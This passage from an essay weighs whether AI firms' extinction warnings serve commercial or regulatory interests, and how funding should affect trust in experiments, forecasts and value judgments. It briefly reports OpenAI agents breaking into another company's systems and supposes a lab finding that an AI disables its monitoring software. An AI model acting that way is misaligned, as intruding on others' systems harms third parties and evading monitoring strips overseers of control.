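Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Others think the companies want rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes the second criticism of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 called for slower development and outside monitors. The article says the cost of compliance would shut out smaller competitors and leave Anthropic and OpenAI in control of the market.

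Lovely intended his 2024 survey of technology executives to test theories that the warnings serve the industry. If they did, the people who had profited most from AI should have been spreading them, but most of the executives dismissed the danger. He also notes in Obsolete that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Even Amodei, who Lovely thought was sincerely worried, had just published a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer".

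One of Lovely's readers replied that different companies can profit from different stories about AI. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that relies on freely shared software, argued against regulating open AI models, while OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should stay closed. Nvidia's indifference to extinction therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has nothing to gain from talking about it. The objection is serious because Lovely's test treats the technology industry as if it had a single interest.

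By September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk had all endorsed some way of pacing AI development. That fits The Dossier's theory better than anything Lovely found in 2024, but it could also reflect real alarm, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July. The two explanations differ on how the leading companies would respond to rules that restrict them more than their rivals, such as a limit that applies only to the largest training runs. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would oppose such a limit.

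Mowshowitz thinks the behaviour of staff refutes the theory that the warnings are marketing. He writes on thezvi that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, so the most worried feel they have to resign before they can speak. A company that wanted to spread the story would presumably let them talk. But companies usually like to control their message, and one that found a chief executive's measured warning useful might still dislike a frightened engineer's. This is better evidence against simple hype than against a plan to influence regulation.

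Lovely concludes that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and that people should judge arguments on their merits. That is sound advice for anyone able to follow the arguments. Even proof that OpenAI warned people in order to sell its products would not discredit most other warnings, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published the year before OpenAI was founded.

### Experiments, forecasts and priorities

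How much the funding matters depends on the kind of claim a centre makes. It matters least for an experiment that others can repeat, because once a team with different funders confirms the result, the first team's donor matters very little. Suppose a donor-funded laboratory reports that an AI system disables its monitoring software, and a sceptical reader's belief in this result rises from 20% to only 22%. A second team with different funders then repeats the test. If that team would confirm a true result with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.05, its confirmation raises her belief to about 84%.

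This protection often fails in practice. Outsiders may not have access to the system, and nobody may want to pay for a repeat.

Forecasts are harder to check, because one century's outcome can't show whether a 25% chance of extinction was right. But people who make such forecasts often predict nearer events too, such as when an AI system will pass a certain test, and those predictions can be scored. A common method counts an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. A good record over many such questions would make a forecaster's funding less important, though skill at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Without a record, readers can consider little more than who the forecasters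 are, who chose them and whether people with other sources of money agree.

Ana's view that runaway AI deserves study before contract labour depends on values as well as facts. No experiment could settle how to weigh people alive now against people who may live in a thousand years. Readers can still follow her reasoning and decide whether they share its values, and the donor's money makes that reasoning neither better nor worse. But they shouldn't treat the number of researchers who agree with Ana as independent support, because donors helped decide how many of them could make a living from such research. Readers should be just as careful when counting papers on bias that the Ford Foundation has paid for.
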